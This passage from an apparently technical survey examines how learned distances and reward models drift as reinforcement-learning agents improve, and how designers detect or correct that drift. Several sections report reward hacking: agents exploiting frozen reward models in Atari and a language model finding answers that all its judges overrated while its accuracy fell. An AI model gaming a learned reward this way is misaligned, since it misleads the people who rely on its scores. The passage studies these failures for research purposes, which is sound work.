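Venkattaramanujam and colleagues warn that ε is hard to set. This matters most when the learned distance is the only way to evaluate the finished agent. With a large ε, the agent may stop far from the goal and still pass, but with an ε small enough to suit the final agent, the untrained agent may never get a reward. The learned distance alone doesn't show which places the designer would accept as the goal.

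The maze experiments avoid this difficulty because the simulator reports the ant's coordinates. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to the route, but it works well for checking whether the ant has reached the goal. Two positions less than one unit apart are usually close enough to count as the same place, and the distance between them doesn't shrink when the ant learns to walk faster.

Images have no equally simple measure. In a separate test, the same researchers trained a distance network on overhead pictures of the ant maze, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the ant covers 20 of the 1,024 pixels. About 40 pixels change whether it moves just far enough that its old and new outlines don't overlap or all the way to the other end of the maze. A pixel-by-pixel comparison therefore can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

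The experimenter can still use the simulator's coordinates to score an agent that sees only images, because the test doesn't have to use the agent's inputs. With a real robot that has a camera, the experimenter may need a tracking system or a person to check where it stopped. That takes money and time, but the experimenter can check a small sample of episodes.

Language models have no coordinates either, so researchers often use a second model as the judge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with small reward models and scored the results with a much larger one. The large judge had learned from the same preference data as the small models, so it might share their errors. They therefore also asked a general-purpose language model that hadn't seen the data to compare answers from before and after training. To offset any preference for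 the answer shown first, they presented each pair in both orders, drew eight verdicts for each order and took the majority.

In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the gold score came from the same large model that supplied the preference labels. Any gap between the predicted and gold scores must therefore come from the small reward model or its limited data. But if the large model favored bad answers, the gold score could not reveal this, because it would share the labels' faults even though it is independent of the learned reward.

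### Comparing the objective with its own past

An experimenter without a second measure of success can still check whether the first one has changed. On the line, several readings would reveal the drift:

| Reading | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps between two fixed cells, 15 apart | 75 | 30 | 15 |
| Predicted steps left at the end of an episode, current network | 15 | 18 | 19 |
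| Predicted steps left at the end of an episode, network saved at p = 0.6 | 15 | 45 | 95 |
| Cells left at the end of an episode | 3 | 9 | 19 |

The current network's reading always stays just below 20, because the threshold ends the episode there.

Tracking fixed reference states takes the least work. The experimenter chooses some pairs of states before training and records the predicted distance between them after every update. The heatmaps from the ant maze are a published example. The method also works for images, because it needs stored pictures rather than coordinates. It can miss a change if the chosen pairs lie away from the agent's usual routes. It also can't show why a distance fell, since the agent may have become faster or the network may have become inaccurate in a region that the agent no longer visits.

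Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a more general comparison, the EPIC distance. It compares two reward functions on a fixed collection of transitions, without training an agent. It first removes differences that could not change the best policy, and then computes

EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues mainly compare a learned reward with the true one, which is rarely available outside benchmarks, but an experimenter can always compare a learned reward with an earlier version of itself.

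EPIC ignores any change of scale, so whether it detects the drift depends on which rewards the experimenter compares. On the line, the learned distance to a cell n cells away is 5n steps at p = 0.6 and n steps at p = 1. If the reward is the negative of the distance, the two rewards correlate perfectly and the EPIC distance is 0, although the radius of the ε-sphere has grown from 3 cells to 19. The experimenter has to compare the threshold rewards instead. With 100 equally weighted cells on one side of the goal, including the goal itself, the reward is 1 in 4 cells at first and in 20 cells at the end. The correlation is then about 0.41 and the EPIC distance about 0.54, a change that would be hard to overlook.

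*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors language-model training with a statistic that tracks how far the reward's variance profile has moved from its starting values. In the run with the larger reward model and no correction for drift, the statistic rose from 0.04 to 0.27 between the second and fifth passes through the data, while the language model's win rate on an outside benchmark fell by 8.1 percentage points. This agreement makes the statistic more credible as a warning, but an experimenter would still need outside results to decide which value should cause concern.

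### Saved networks and stopping points

Saving old copies of the distance network takes little storage, and scoring new episodes with them takes little computation. On the line, the network from p = 0.6 puts the final agent 95 steps from its goal, so the episode does not count as a success. A similar check has been used in image generation, where a generator makes pictures and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Both change during training, so their scores against each other don't show clear progress. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) ran a tournament between 20 saved generators and discriminators from one training run. The results tracked progress about as well as a classifier trained on the same kind of image, photographs of house numbers.

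An old objective can score new behaviour incorrectly. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, agents exploited reward models that were no longer being updated, so a high score from an old model is weak evidence of success if the agent also trains against it. A low score can also be wrong, because if the agent discovers a shortcut, the old distance network may score a success as a failure when that route was not in its training data.

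The reverse test avoids some of this ambiguity. The experimenter saves early failed episodes and scores them again with the current network. If an old attempt that ended 15 cells short now counts as a success, the agent's behaviour can't explain the difference, because the episode hasn't changed. This requires only stored states, although the network may be less reliable in places the agent no longer visits.

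The most direct way to measure the drift is to record the ant's true position at the end of each training episode. This requires coordinates, or a person who compares the last picture of each episode with the goal. Coverage is a less direct measure. If a test episode continues until the ant comes within one unit of the goal, the ant may walk past the point where training would have stopped it, and coverage would be high despite a large sphere. The coverage results therefore show that the ants stayed competent, but not how early they had been stopping during training.

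When the true reward is unknown and only the learned distance is available, a ratio can help identify the best saved version of an agent. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that a learned reward can train the agent well and still be a poor basis for this choice, because the network behind the reward also changes during training. It proposes dividing the agent's reward by the expert's reward under the same network, so that errors common to both cancel.

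The same idea works on the line. The distance left at the end of an episode is 15, 18 and 19 steps at the three stages, which looks almost constant. The distance between two fixed cells 40 apart falls from 200 steps to 80 and then 40. The ratio of the first distance to the second rises from 0.075 to 0.225 and then 0.475, which correctly shows that the agent is stopping farther away. In a maze the ratio would be less accurate, because distances along practised routes shrink more than others.

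### Training a new agent

A test that takes more compute is to train a new agent on the frozen reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did on Atari games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used this test to show that the first agent's performance is a poor guide to the quality of its reward model. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they trained the first agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps while it supplied clips for a reward model, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more training steps, the first agent earned a higher true reward, but new agents trained on the frozen reward model earned less. They suggest that the longer runs produced too many clips of good running, so the reward model gave little guidance to an untrained agent.

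The second environment had two rooms, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inner one. Some new agents earned almost nothing when a single network had learned the reward, but every new agent did at least as well as the first when the reward was averaged over five networks. The first agent performed about the same in both cases, so watching it would not have revealed the problem.

The length of the new training run can also change how good the learned reward appears. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with human-written rewards and learns corrections to them from simulated preferences. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose management. With much longer training, the pandemic agent improved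 further but the glucose agent got worse. The paper recommends training a new agent for as many steps as the correction process used.

This test needs at least one more complete training run, and the experimenter still needs a true measure of success to judge the result. On the line, a beginner that trains with the final distance network only has to come within 19 cells of the goal, so its reported success would be high from the start. The experimenter might become suspicious because, at p = 0.6, the new agent finishes in about 105 steps, while the original beginner needed 185, but they would have to check the agent's position to confirm the fault.

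### Disagreement between several networks

Strouse and colleagues used disagreement between networks as a bonus, and Lee and colleagues used it as a penalty, but it can also serve as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks. At one model size, the summarization reward models picked the human-preferred summary in 69.3% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points, so they looked almost interchangeable on ordinary data. Eisenstein and colleagues then trained a language model against one of them and, every 2,000 steps, checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked its new summaries. Agreement fell during training, especially when the reward models had different pretraining and the penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour was weak.

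But the reward models also shared mistakes. Those trained to judge summary quality favoured long-winded summaries, while those trained to judge factual accuracy favoured very short ones. The reason that disagreement misses such errors is simple. If network i gives the score

score = true quality + c + eᵢ

where c is an error that all the networks share and eᵢ is its own error, then the difference between networks 1 and 2 is e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels, however large it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly describes disagreement as "blind to an error shared by all judges".

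*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure in a language model trained on several other models' judgements. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the combined reward kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that all the judging models rated highly.

An ensemble is poor at detecting the expanding ε-sphere. Five distance networks trained on the same fast agent's data will all predict about 19 steps for 19 cells, and they may agree more closely as the agent's trips become more regular. Disagreement between networks is better for detecting impossible goals that a single network wrongly marks as achieved. It would reveal that the distance shrinks as the agent improves only if the networks had learned from agents of different skill, as the copies saved during training already have.

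## Remedies that change the training data

The ε-sphere grows because the distance network trains on trips made by an improving agent. A designer can avoid this by taking some or all of the data from another source, such as random actions, older episodes or recorded video. Reward models have the opposite problem when they train only on data from an old policy, and a designer can adjust those data too.

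### Random actions after each episode

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues recommend random actions. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The agent pursues a goal until the learned distance falls below ε or time runs out.
2. The program then takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, starting wherever the agent stopped.
3. The distance network trains only on the states from these random steps, and the policy trains only on the steps before them.
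4. After a success, the states from the random steps also become candidates for new goals.

The robot can find new goals by continuing with random actions from the end of an episode, and every candidate goal is then a state it has reached. Placing the robot at an old goal and letting it move from there would be the most direct method, but this requires putting the robot in any chosen state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

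The rule for choosing random actions never changes, so neither does the average number of steps between two given states. For example, if a walker on a line steps left or right with equal probability for 100 steps, the walks that reach a cell 3 places to the right take about 21 steps on average to get there. This average stays the same however well trained the agent is.

The average depends on the length of the walk. With 400 random steps, more of the slow walks finish, and the average rises to about 45. The experimenter therefore has to choose ε and the walk length together and then keep both fixed. The walk also has to last longer than ε, because otherwise every target is below the threshold and the network is never trained on a pair of states that should fail the test.

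In the ant maze, the region near the reference location still grew somewhat, though much less than with the agent's own trips. One possible reason is that a skilled ant is moving fast when its episode ends, so its first random steps may carry it further than a beginner's. The number of steps between two complete states, including velocities, would stay the same, but a network that compares only positions would learn shorter distances. The changing start points of the walks may also contribute. Starting the same random policy from a fixed set of states throughout training would test both explanations.

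Random walks also cover little ground. On the line, fewer than one in twenty walks of 100 steps reaches a cell 20 places to the right. The network therefore has almost no data on distant pairs and has to extrapolate. An estimate of 200 steps instead of 400 does no harm, because both are far above ε. But if the estimate is below ε, the episode ends far from the goal and the random walk begins there. The walk is unlikely to reach the goal, so the error can persist.

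Venkattaramanujam and colleagues note that any other policy could replace the random one. The distance is just as stable if that policy never changes. A copy of the agent saved at p = 0.75 would cover about 50 cells in 100 steps, so it would supply data on pairs that are farther apart. The experimenter would then have to choose ε to suit that copy's speed.

The extra steps take up a growing share of the agent's experience as episodes get shorter. Suppose the goal is 40 cells away and the region around it stays at 3 cells, leaving the agent 37 cells to cover. This takes 185 steps on average at p = 0.6 and 37 at p = 1. If 100 random steps follow every episode, their share of all steps rises from 35% to 73%. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues reply that these steps also produce goals. A network that generates goals sometimes outputs impossible ones, and the agent learns nothing from pursuing those.

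Training the distance on random data was designed as a remedy for the expanding ε-sphere, and the heatmaps compare it with on-policy training. The experiments show that random data make the distance more stable, but they don't show that the agent improves, because both versions achieved similar coverage.

### Old steps and recent steps

Many agents already store their past episodes, so they can train the distance on old data without collecting more. The agent in *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* stores up to 1,000,000 steps. It refits its distance network every 50,000 to 100,000 steps, but only on the latest 100,000.

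To see what this choice does, suppose an agent on the line takes 5 steps per cell during its first 100,000 steps of training and 1 step per cell after that. After 1,000,000 steps, with ε = 20 and equal weight for every stored step, the choice of data gives these results:

| Data for the distance | Average steps per cell | Farthest cell that counts as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 100,000 steps | 1 | 19 |
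| All 1,000,000 steps | 1.4 | 14 |
| Half from the first 100,000 steps, half from the latest 100,000 | 3 | 6 |

Using the whole store only delays the growth. After another 100,000 steps, new data will have replaced all the slow trips, and the region will reach cell 19. A permanent sample of early trips limits the growth for good, but the resulting distance doesn't match the number of steps any real agent takes. For a trip of 10 cells, the network predicts 30 steps, while the beginner needs 50 and the expert needs 10.

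Recent data suit the agent in *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* because it uses the learned distance to choose goals to practise, and old trips would make a goal look harder than it now is. The test for success can use straight-line distance, so that it doesn't get easier if the learned distance shrinks. However, a training set of recent data loses the places the agent has stopped visiting.

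This network's bins get wider as the distance increases. In an example with trajectories of up to 50 steps, the last of five bins covers roughly 21 to 50 steps. A trip that shortens from 50 steps to 25 stays in the same bin, so this network would miss some of the drift that a network predicting exact step counts would follow.

The experiments covered three robot-arm tasks and one ant-navigation task, with four training runs each. Agents learned faster with the chosen goals than with random ones, though in most tasks both groups reached the same final level. The experiments compared ways of choosing goals and didn't compare recent data with older data or test for drift.

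Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) come closer to comparing new data with old in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. Their agent, LEXA, learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. One policy explores, and another, the achiever, learns to reach goals given as images. Both train on imagined episodes that the world model generates. The distance network learns from the achiever's latest imagined episodes, so its data are fully on-policy, and generating them takes no steps in the real environment.

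Mendonca and colleagues acknowledge that this distance depends on the policy but see its change during training as an advantage. As the achiever improves, its step counts get closer to the smallest number possible, which is what they want the distance to measure. When they trained the distance network on stored real episodes instead of new imagined data, the success rate in a task with a robot arm and two blocks levelled off slightly lower. The comparison changed both the source and the age of the data, so it doesn't show that age caused the difference.

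A shrinking distance also does less harm to LEXA, because its reward is the negative of the distance and no threshold ends the episode early. If every distance halves, the same state is still closest to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues judged success independently of the learned distance, by whether the arm had placed the blocks within 10 centimetres of their correct positions.

A designer could also use a world model to start imagined random walks from any stored state. This would remove both the extra real steps that random rollouts need and their dependence on where the latest episodes ended. Mendonca and colleagues didn't try this, and the distances would be only as good as the model's predictions.

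### Pairs from different trajectories

A distance network trained only on pairs from the same trajectory has no examples of states too far apart to occur in one trajectory. LEXA therefore adds negatives, which are pairs of images from two different trajectories, and labels each pair with the maximum distance, the length of an imagined episode. Negatives make up a tenth of the training pairs.

Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025), in *VLD*, illustrate the error that this corrects. They trained a network to estimate the distance between two camera images, with a maximum of 100 steps, and compared a kitchen with the inside of a spaceship. The network predicted about 102 steps when its training data included negatives, but 50, about the middle of the range, when it didn't. An agent using the second network with a threshold of 60 steps would count as having reached the spaceship while standing in the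 kitchen.

In LEXA's block tasks, the agent learned more slowly without negatives. Mendonca and colleagues suggest that the distance was unreliable for images more than one imagined episode apart. Across all four sets of tasks, they also compared the full method with a simpler reward based on how similar two images look to the world model:

| Tasks | Success with learned distance | Success with image similarity |
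|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Two blocks | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Four-legged robot poses | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Walking robot poses | 36.7% | 73.1% |

The learned distance did better when the agent had to move objects, and image similarity did better when the robot only had to match a pose. These experiments tested the whole distance method, so they don't show how much the negatives contributed.

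Negatives don't stop the drift. Suppose that one in ten training examples for every pair of cells on the line is a negative with a label of 100. A network trained on squared error then predicts

0.9 × average step count + 10

With ε = 20, a cell counts as the goal when its real step counts average below 11.1. The region is smaller than without negatives, but its reach still grows fivefold, from 2.2 cells at p = 0.6 to 11.1 cells at p = 1. This is because labeling the negatives 100 lowers the threshold on real step counts but doesn't change how those counts shrink as p rises.

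Some negatives are also wrong. If two episodes pass through the same doorway, the program will label two neighbouring states as far apart. This happens most near a shared start state. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues avoid negatives and warn that they could cause problems for an agent that learns online and can't start from arbitrary states. Mendonca and colleagues limit the harm by using a 10% share of negatives, chosen from 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%.

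### A distance fitted in advance

A designer can also train and freeze the distance network before training the policy, so the distance doesn't change as the policy improves. Milikic and colleagues did this for robots that navigate with a camera.

Their data consisted of about 3,000 hours of video: 1,720 hours of people walking outdoors, 1,150 hours of simulated walks through scanned buildings, and the rest mostly from wearable cameras and robots. The label for two frames of the same video was the number of frames between them, up to 100. They adjusted the frame rate to the camera's speed so that neighbouring frames were about 25 centimetres apart.

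This adjustment matters for the ε-sphere because it makes the count measure path length instead of time, so running and strolling along the same route produce about the same label. Only detours still make the distance longer. A designer could adjust a learning agent's own episodes the same way, but would need to measure how far the agent moved between frames.

Milikic and colleagues then trained a navigation policy in a simulator. The policy received the true distance to the goal, distorted by GeoNoise, a small network that imitates the errors of the video-trained distance. At test time they replaced this input with the video-trained network's predictions, without any further training. They measured success in two collections of scanned buildings, HM3D and Gibson:

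| Distance used to train the policy | HM3D, same distance | HM3D, learned distance | Gibson, same distance | Gibson, learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance with GeoNoise | 90.2% | 58.7% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| True distance with generic noise | 94.4% | 4.9% | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| Learned distance | – | 30.8% | – | 56.6% |

The first policy did about 32 percentage points worse in HM3D and 16 worse in Gibson after the learned distance replaced the original one. The policy trained with generic noise did slightly better before the replacement but almost always failed after it. Unlike the learned distance, generic noise doesn't depend on where the camera is pointing. With GeoNoise, the policy learned to turn around and compare directions before moving.

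These figures measure how well a frozen distance can guide an agent, not how well it works as a reward, because the reward in Milikic and colleagues' method uses the simulator's true distance. They built the method to move policies from simulation to real robots and did not test it against drift. On a physical robot, it succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, compared with 15 for a method that learned everything in simulation.

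A frozen network also can't learn about states missing from the video. In most of the training videos the camera faces the direction of travel, so it usually sees part of the goal as it gets close. A learning policy also looks in other directions. Milikic and colleagues tested whether the network could pick the viewpoint nearer the goal from pairs in which the goal was not visible. It was right 65% of the time when one viewpoint was in the goal's room and the other outside it, but only 53% of the time when both were outside, barely better than chance. An agent that relied on this distance would get little guidance outside the goal's room, and more practice wouldn't improve the distance.

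The choice of video also matters. A network trained only on simulated walks ordered the frames of real outdoor videos by distance with a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Adding real video to the training data raised the correlation to 0.69. A network trained only on real video reached correlations of only about 0.1 in simulation. It also did poorly on new real video, so the change of setting can't be the only cause. Milikic and colleagues blame the walking videos, in which people often have no clear destination.

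A frozen distance can also be small in places far from the goal. In 28% of the failures in HM3D and 29% in Gibson (about 12% and 7% of all attempts), the agent stopped at a view that looked like the goal image. In some of these cases, it had found the right object but was looking at it from the wrong place. If the distance served as a reward, a policy could learn to seek out such views, much as the Atari agents exploited frozen reward models. Freezing the distance prevents the goal region from growing but doesn't remove faraway places that the region wrongly includes.

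### Reweighting old preferences

Preferences between the original language model's answers become less relevant as training changes the model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the reward model without collecting new answers or labels:

1. They fit a reward model to preferences between the original model's answers.
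2. They train the language model against it for 100,000 samples.
3. They give each old pair of answers a weight that is higher if the current model is more likely to produce those answers.
4. They refit the reward model with these weights and continue training the language model.

They run two or three rounds of training, the first with the uncorrected reward model. The weight for a pair of answers a and b is

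weight = [ P_now(a) × P_now(b) ] / [ P_old(a) × P_old(b) ]

where P_old and P_now are the probabilities that the original and current models give those answers. If the current model is three times as likely to give answer a and half as likely to give answer b, the weight is 1.5.

The weights add no information, but they direct a reward model's limited capacity to where accuracy matters most. Ackermann and colleagues show this with a task where the policy chooses a point on a plane. The true reward has many peaks and valleys, and the reward model has only four hidden units, so it can't fit the whole surface. With ordinary training, the model becomes inaccurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the policy stops improving. Reweighting makes the model more accurate around the policy's current choices, and the policy gets close to the best possible result in three rounds.

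Large weights make the estimate unreliable. If one comparison out of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have 0.1, that comparison accounts for 91% of the total weight, so one mistaken judgement could determine the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight increases tenfold, keeping the same bound takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

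In the language experiments, they therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, among other adjustments. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014 and one in a million into 0.986. Long answers can have much more extreme ratios, but even one in 10¹⁰⁰ becomes 0.79, so the correction is far weaker than the formula for the weights suggests.

The results still improved. For most experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. On a summarization task, the share of answers that it preferred to the reference summaries was

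| Language model | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, with Qwen rising from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano instead supplied the preferences and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds.

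Reweighting may explain only part of this gain, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. After each round, the penalty is measured from the latest model instead of the original. In single runs with the smallest model, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty, and keeping the first reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The difference between 67.5% and 68.6% is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the new penalty could account for nearly all of the two-round gain. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would show how much the weights contribute.

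Unlike LEXA and the video-trained distance, this method directly targets the mismatch between a learned objective and a changing policy. But it moves the objective towards the current policy, whereas training on random rollouts keeps the distance independent of that policy. If the same weights were applied to step counts, the trips that the skilled agent now makes would count for more, and the ε-sphere would grow again.

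A designer could reverse the weights so that the current agent's trips count as if a fixed, slower policy had produced them. This would need no random steps after each episode, but each trip's weight would be the product of a ratio for every action. If the two policies' probabilities differed by only 10% at each step, the weight for a 60-step trip could reach 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. A few trips would then largely determine the learned distance, and flattening the weights to prevent this would make the distance depend heavily on the current policy again.

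## Remedies that change the threshold or the distance

A designer can also keep training the distance network on the agent's own trips but change how the agent uses the learned distance. The designer can lower the threshold as the agent improves, or remove it. Another approach is to learn a distance that depends on the environment instead of the agent's current speed.

### Lowering ε as the agent improves

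Venkattaramanujam and colleagues suggest setting ε separately for each goal and lowering it as the agent gets better at reaching that goal. They leave the design of such an algorithm for future work. On the line, the region's boundary lies ε × (2p − 1) cells from the goal, so keeping it at 4 cells requires

ε = 4 / (2p − 1)

| p | ε that keeps the boundary at 4 cells | Boundary if ε stays at 20 |
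|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 4 cells |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10 cells |
| 0.9 | 5 | 16 cells |
| 1 | 4 | 20 cells |

The formula needs the agent's speed in cells per step, which a distance measured in steps doesn't provide. The success rate can't replace the speed, because on the line it is above 99% for both the beginner and the expert.

A pair of reference states could supply the missing information. The designer picks two cells 4 apart before training and, after every update, sets ε to the predicted distance between them. This gives exactly the values in the table. It would also work with images, since the designer only has to choose two pictures of places just far enough apart to count as different.

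But a single reference pair works only if the agent speeds up equally everywhere. Suppose it needs 1 step per cell near that pair but still 5 steps per cell near another goal. With ε = 4, only that goal's own cell would count as success, so the agent would face the strictest test where it is least skilled. This is a good reason to make ε depend on the goal. Since every episode starts from the same state, the program could set ε to a tenth of the predicted distance from the start to the goal. This again gives the values in the table for a goal 40 cells away, but for a goal 10 cells away it would put the boundary only 1 cell from the goal.

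A low threshold also makes the region more sensitive to the network's errors. If its predictions are 2 steps too low, the boundary moves out by 0.4 cells at p = 0.6 but by 2 cells, half the intended radius, at p = 1.

### Thresholds based on recent attempts

A related problem arises in hierarchical agents, where a high-level policy picks a subgoal and a low-level policy tries to reach it. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues argued in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a fixed threshold can make subgoals impossible for a beginner and too easy for an expert. Their method records how far from the subgoal each of the last 1,000 attempts ended and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of those errors. At the 0.25 quantile, for example, a quarter of those attempts ended within the threshold. Each coordinate of the subgoal has its own threshold,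 and an attempt has to meet all of them.

They added this rule to two existing algorithms, HAC and HiTS, in four simulated environments. In one, a ship has to pass a drawbridge at the moment it opens. The table shows HAC's average success rates there for three initial thresholds, given as multiples of the value that the original algorithm used:

| Initial threshold | Fixed threshold | Adaptive, 0.1 quantile | Adaptive, 0.5 quantile |
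|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 98.5% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 92.6% | 19.9% |

With a suitable quantile, the initial threshold hardly matters, but the designer still has to find that quantile. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report better results in seven of the eight combinations of algorithm and environment when starting from the original thresholds. That count uses the best quantile for each combination, and two of the seven are ties in the listed averages. Most of the other five gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

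The distance in these experiments is the difference between the coordinates where the attempt ended and those of the subgoal. It isn't learned, so it doesn't shrink when the agent gets faster. The experiments therefore support adapting the threshold but don't test whether it works against an expanding ε-sphere.

A quantile rule might still work with a learned distance. If every predicted distance shrinks to a fifth of its value, the recorded errors and their quantile do too, and the region keeps its size. The program would have to rescore the stored end states with the current network, because errors recorded with an older network would be too large. Also, if attempts end as soon as the agent enters the region, almost every recorded error lies below the current threshold, so the threshold keeps falling until the agent starts to miss.

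### Using the distance as a cost

Hartikainen and colleagues do without a threshold. Their method, dynamical distance learning, repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores it.
2. The program fits the distance network to step counts from recent episodes.
3. Either a person picks a goal from the recent states, or the program takes the state farthest from the start according to the learned distance.
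4. The policy trains to minimise its total distance from the goal over the whole episode.

The quantity in the last step is

total cost = d(s₀, g) + γ d(s₁, g) + γ² d(s₂, g) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through and γ is the discount factor. With γ close to 1, a direct trip of 10 steps costs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, and one of 20 steps costs 210. A trip that takes twice as long therefore costs almost four times as much.

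Hartikainen and colleagues also add up the distances to discourage the risky route in their two-path example, because an agent in the trap stays far from the goal and its total keeps growing. But no recorded trip leads from the trap to the goal, so this works only if the network happens to predict a large distance there. In the simulated valve task, a version that moved to states with a smaller distance, without adding up later distances, failed to learn from either images or a compact state. The simulator is deterministic, so the trap argument can't explain this failure, which they say they don't fully understand.

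### Why a shrinking distance can lead to the shortest path

An appendix to their paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this procedure ends with the shortest path. Let π be the current policy, d its exact distance, and π′ the policy with the lowest total cost under d. In a deterministic environment, π′ never takes more steps than π from any state to any goal. If both take the same number of steps from every state to every goal, they already follow the shortest paths.

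The proof of the first claim is by contradiction. Suppose π′ is slower than π from some states, and pick the one closest to the goal under π. From that state, π′ takes longer but its total cost is no higher than π's, so at some moment π′ must be closer to the goal than π would have been. But π′ is at least as fast as π from every state closer than the one picked, so it can't arrive later.

For the second claim, suppose π is slower than the shortest path from some states, and pick the one with the shortest true distance to the goal. A better action there leads to a state from which π already follows the shortest path. Taking that action reaches the goal sooner than π does, so π′ must differ from π.

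The proof assumes that the policy trains to completion before the program refits the distance. The real algorithm alternates between small updates to the policy and the distance, and Hartikainen and colleagues expect the result to still hold. The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that the distance is exact for every state, including those the agent never visits. The agent that always takes the detour around a table, for example, has no data on the shortcut, so the network has to extrapolate the distances along it. The agent acts randomly for the last tenth of each episode, but these actions explore only the area around where it has ended up.

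In this argument, the distance is supposed to shrink, because it approaches the length of the shortest path. As with LEXA, the shrinking also does less harm during training than it would with a threshold, because scaling every distance by the same factor doesn't change the best policy. The cost reaches zero only at the goal, so the agent keeps practising the final steps to it.

However, the learning algorithm that Hartikainen and colleagues use, soft actor-critic, also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If the distances shrink but the weight of the bonus stays the same, the bonus has relatively more influence and the policy becomes more random.

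Uneven shrinking is a bigger problem. Suppose one route to the goal is 10 cells long and another is 8. For a beginner that takes 5 steps per cell, the distances are 50 and 40. If the agent then practises only the longer route, that route's distance falls to 10 and the other stays at 40. The agent now has little reason to try the shorter route, even though it could learn to finish it in 8 steps. The distance favours what the agent has practised, even though no failure counts as a success.

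### Turning a valve with ten choices

In Hartikainen and colleagues' valve task, a real robot hand with nine joints had to learn to turn a valve by 180 degrees from 32-by-32-pixel camera images. Every 10,000 steps, a person looked at the previous goal image and the final images of the last ten episodes, and picked the one closest to the desired result. The person made all ten choices in the first four hours of an eight-hour run. The hand learned the task about as well as an agent with a hand-designed reward based on the true valve angle.

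The valve's angle was measured independently of the learned distance, so a drifting distance could not have inflated this result. But the result is weak evidence about a distance trained only on the current policy's data, because the distance network trained on the latest 100,000 steps, about half of the whole run. The hand took roughly 100,000 steps in the first four hours, judging by the ten choices made at intervals of 10,000 steps.

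### Letting the threshold vanish

Making ε so small that its growth doesn't matter, instead of adapting it, normally fails because the learner then rarely reaches its goals. Blier and Ollivier (2021) explain in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that when movement is noisy and a goal has n coordinates, the chance of landing within ε of it is proportional to εⁿ for small ε. With six coordinates, halving ε makes success 64 times rarer. In their six-dimensional experiment, a standard goal-conditioned learner no longer learned anything.

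They get around this by working out mathematically what happens as ε goes to zero. They divide the reward by the volume of the region around the goal, so the reward grows as success becomes rarer. In the limit, the average effect of the reward on training has a simple formula, and the agent doesn't have to wait for a success. For each step from s to s′ with action a, and for a randomly drawn goal g, their algorithm makes two changes:

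- It raises q(s, a, g₀), where g₀ is the goal that the agent achieves simply by being in s.
- It moves q(s, a, g) towards γ times the highest q(s′, a′, g) over the next actions a′.

Every state achieves some goal, so every step contributes information about rewards. The estimate q is a probability density, or probability per unit of volume. For any one goal, it ranks actions correctly but doesn't give the chance of success.

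This method has no learned distance and no region that could grow, but it needs a known rule for which goal each state achieves, such as reading the ant's coordinates. Deciding whether a trained robot stopped close enough to the goal also requires a tolerance. Blier and Ollivier tested their algorithms only in toy environments and found that training was noisier than with hindsight experience replay.

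They also prove that hindsight experience replay is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every state. In environments with randomness, it can overrate actions that reached a goal by luck. In their example, one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Hindsight replay treats each outcome as a successful attempt to reach that place, so the agent learns to choose this action every time. Step-count regression has a similar flaw because it counts steps only from attempts that reached the goal.

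### Keeping the fastest trip

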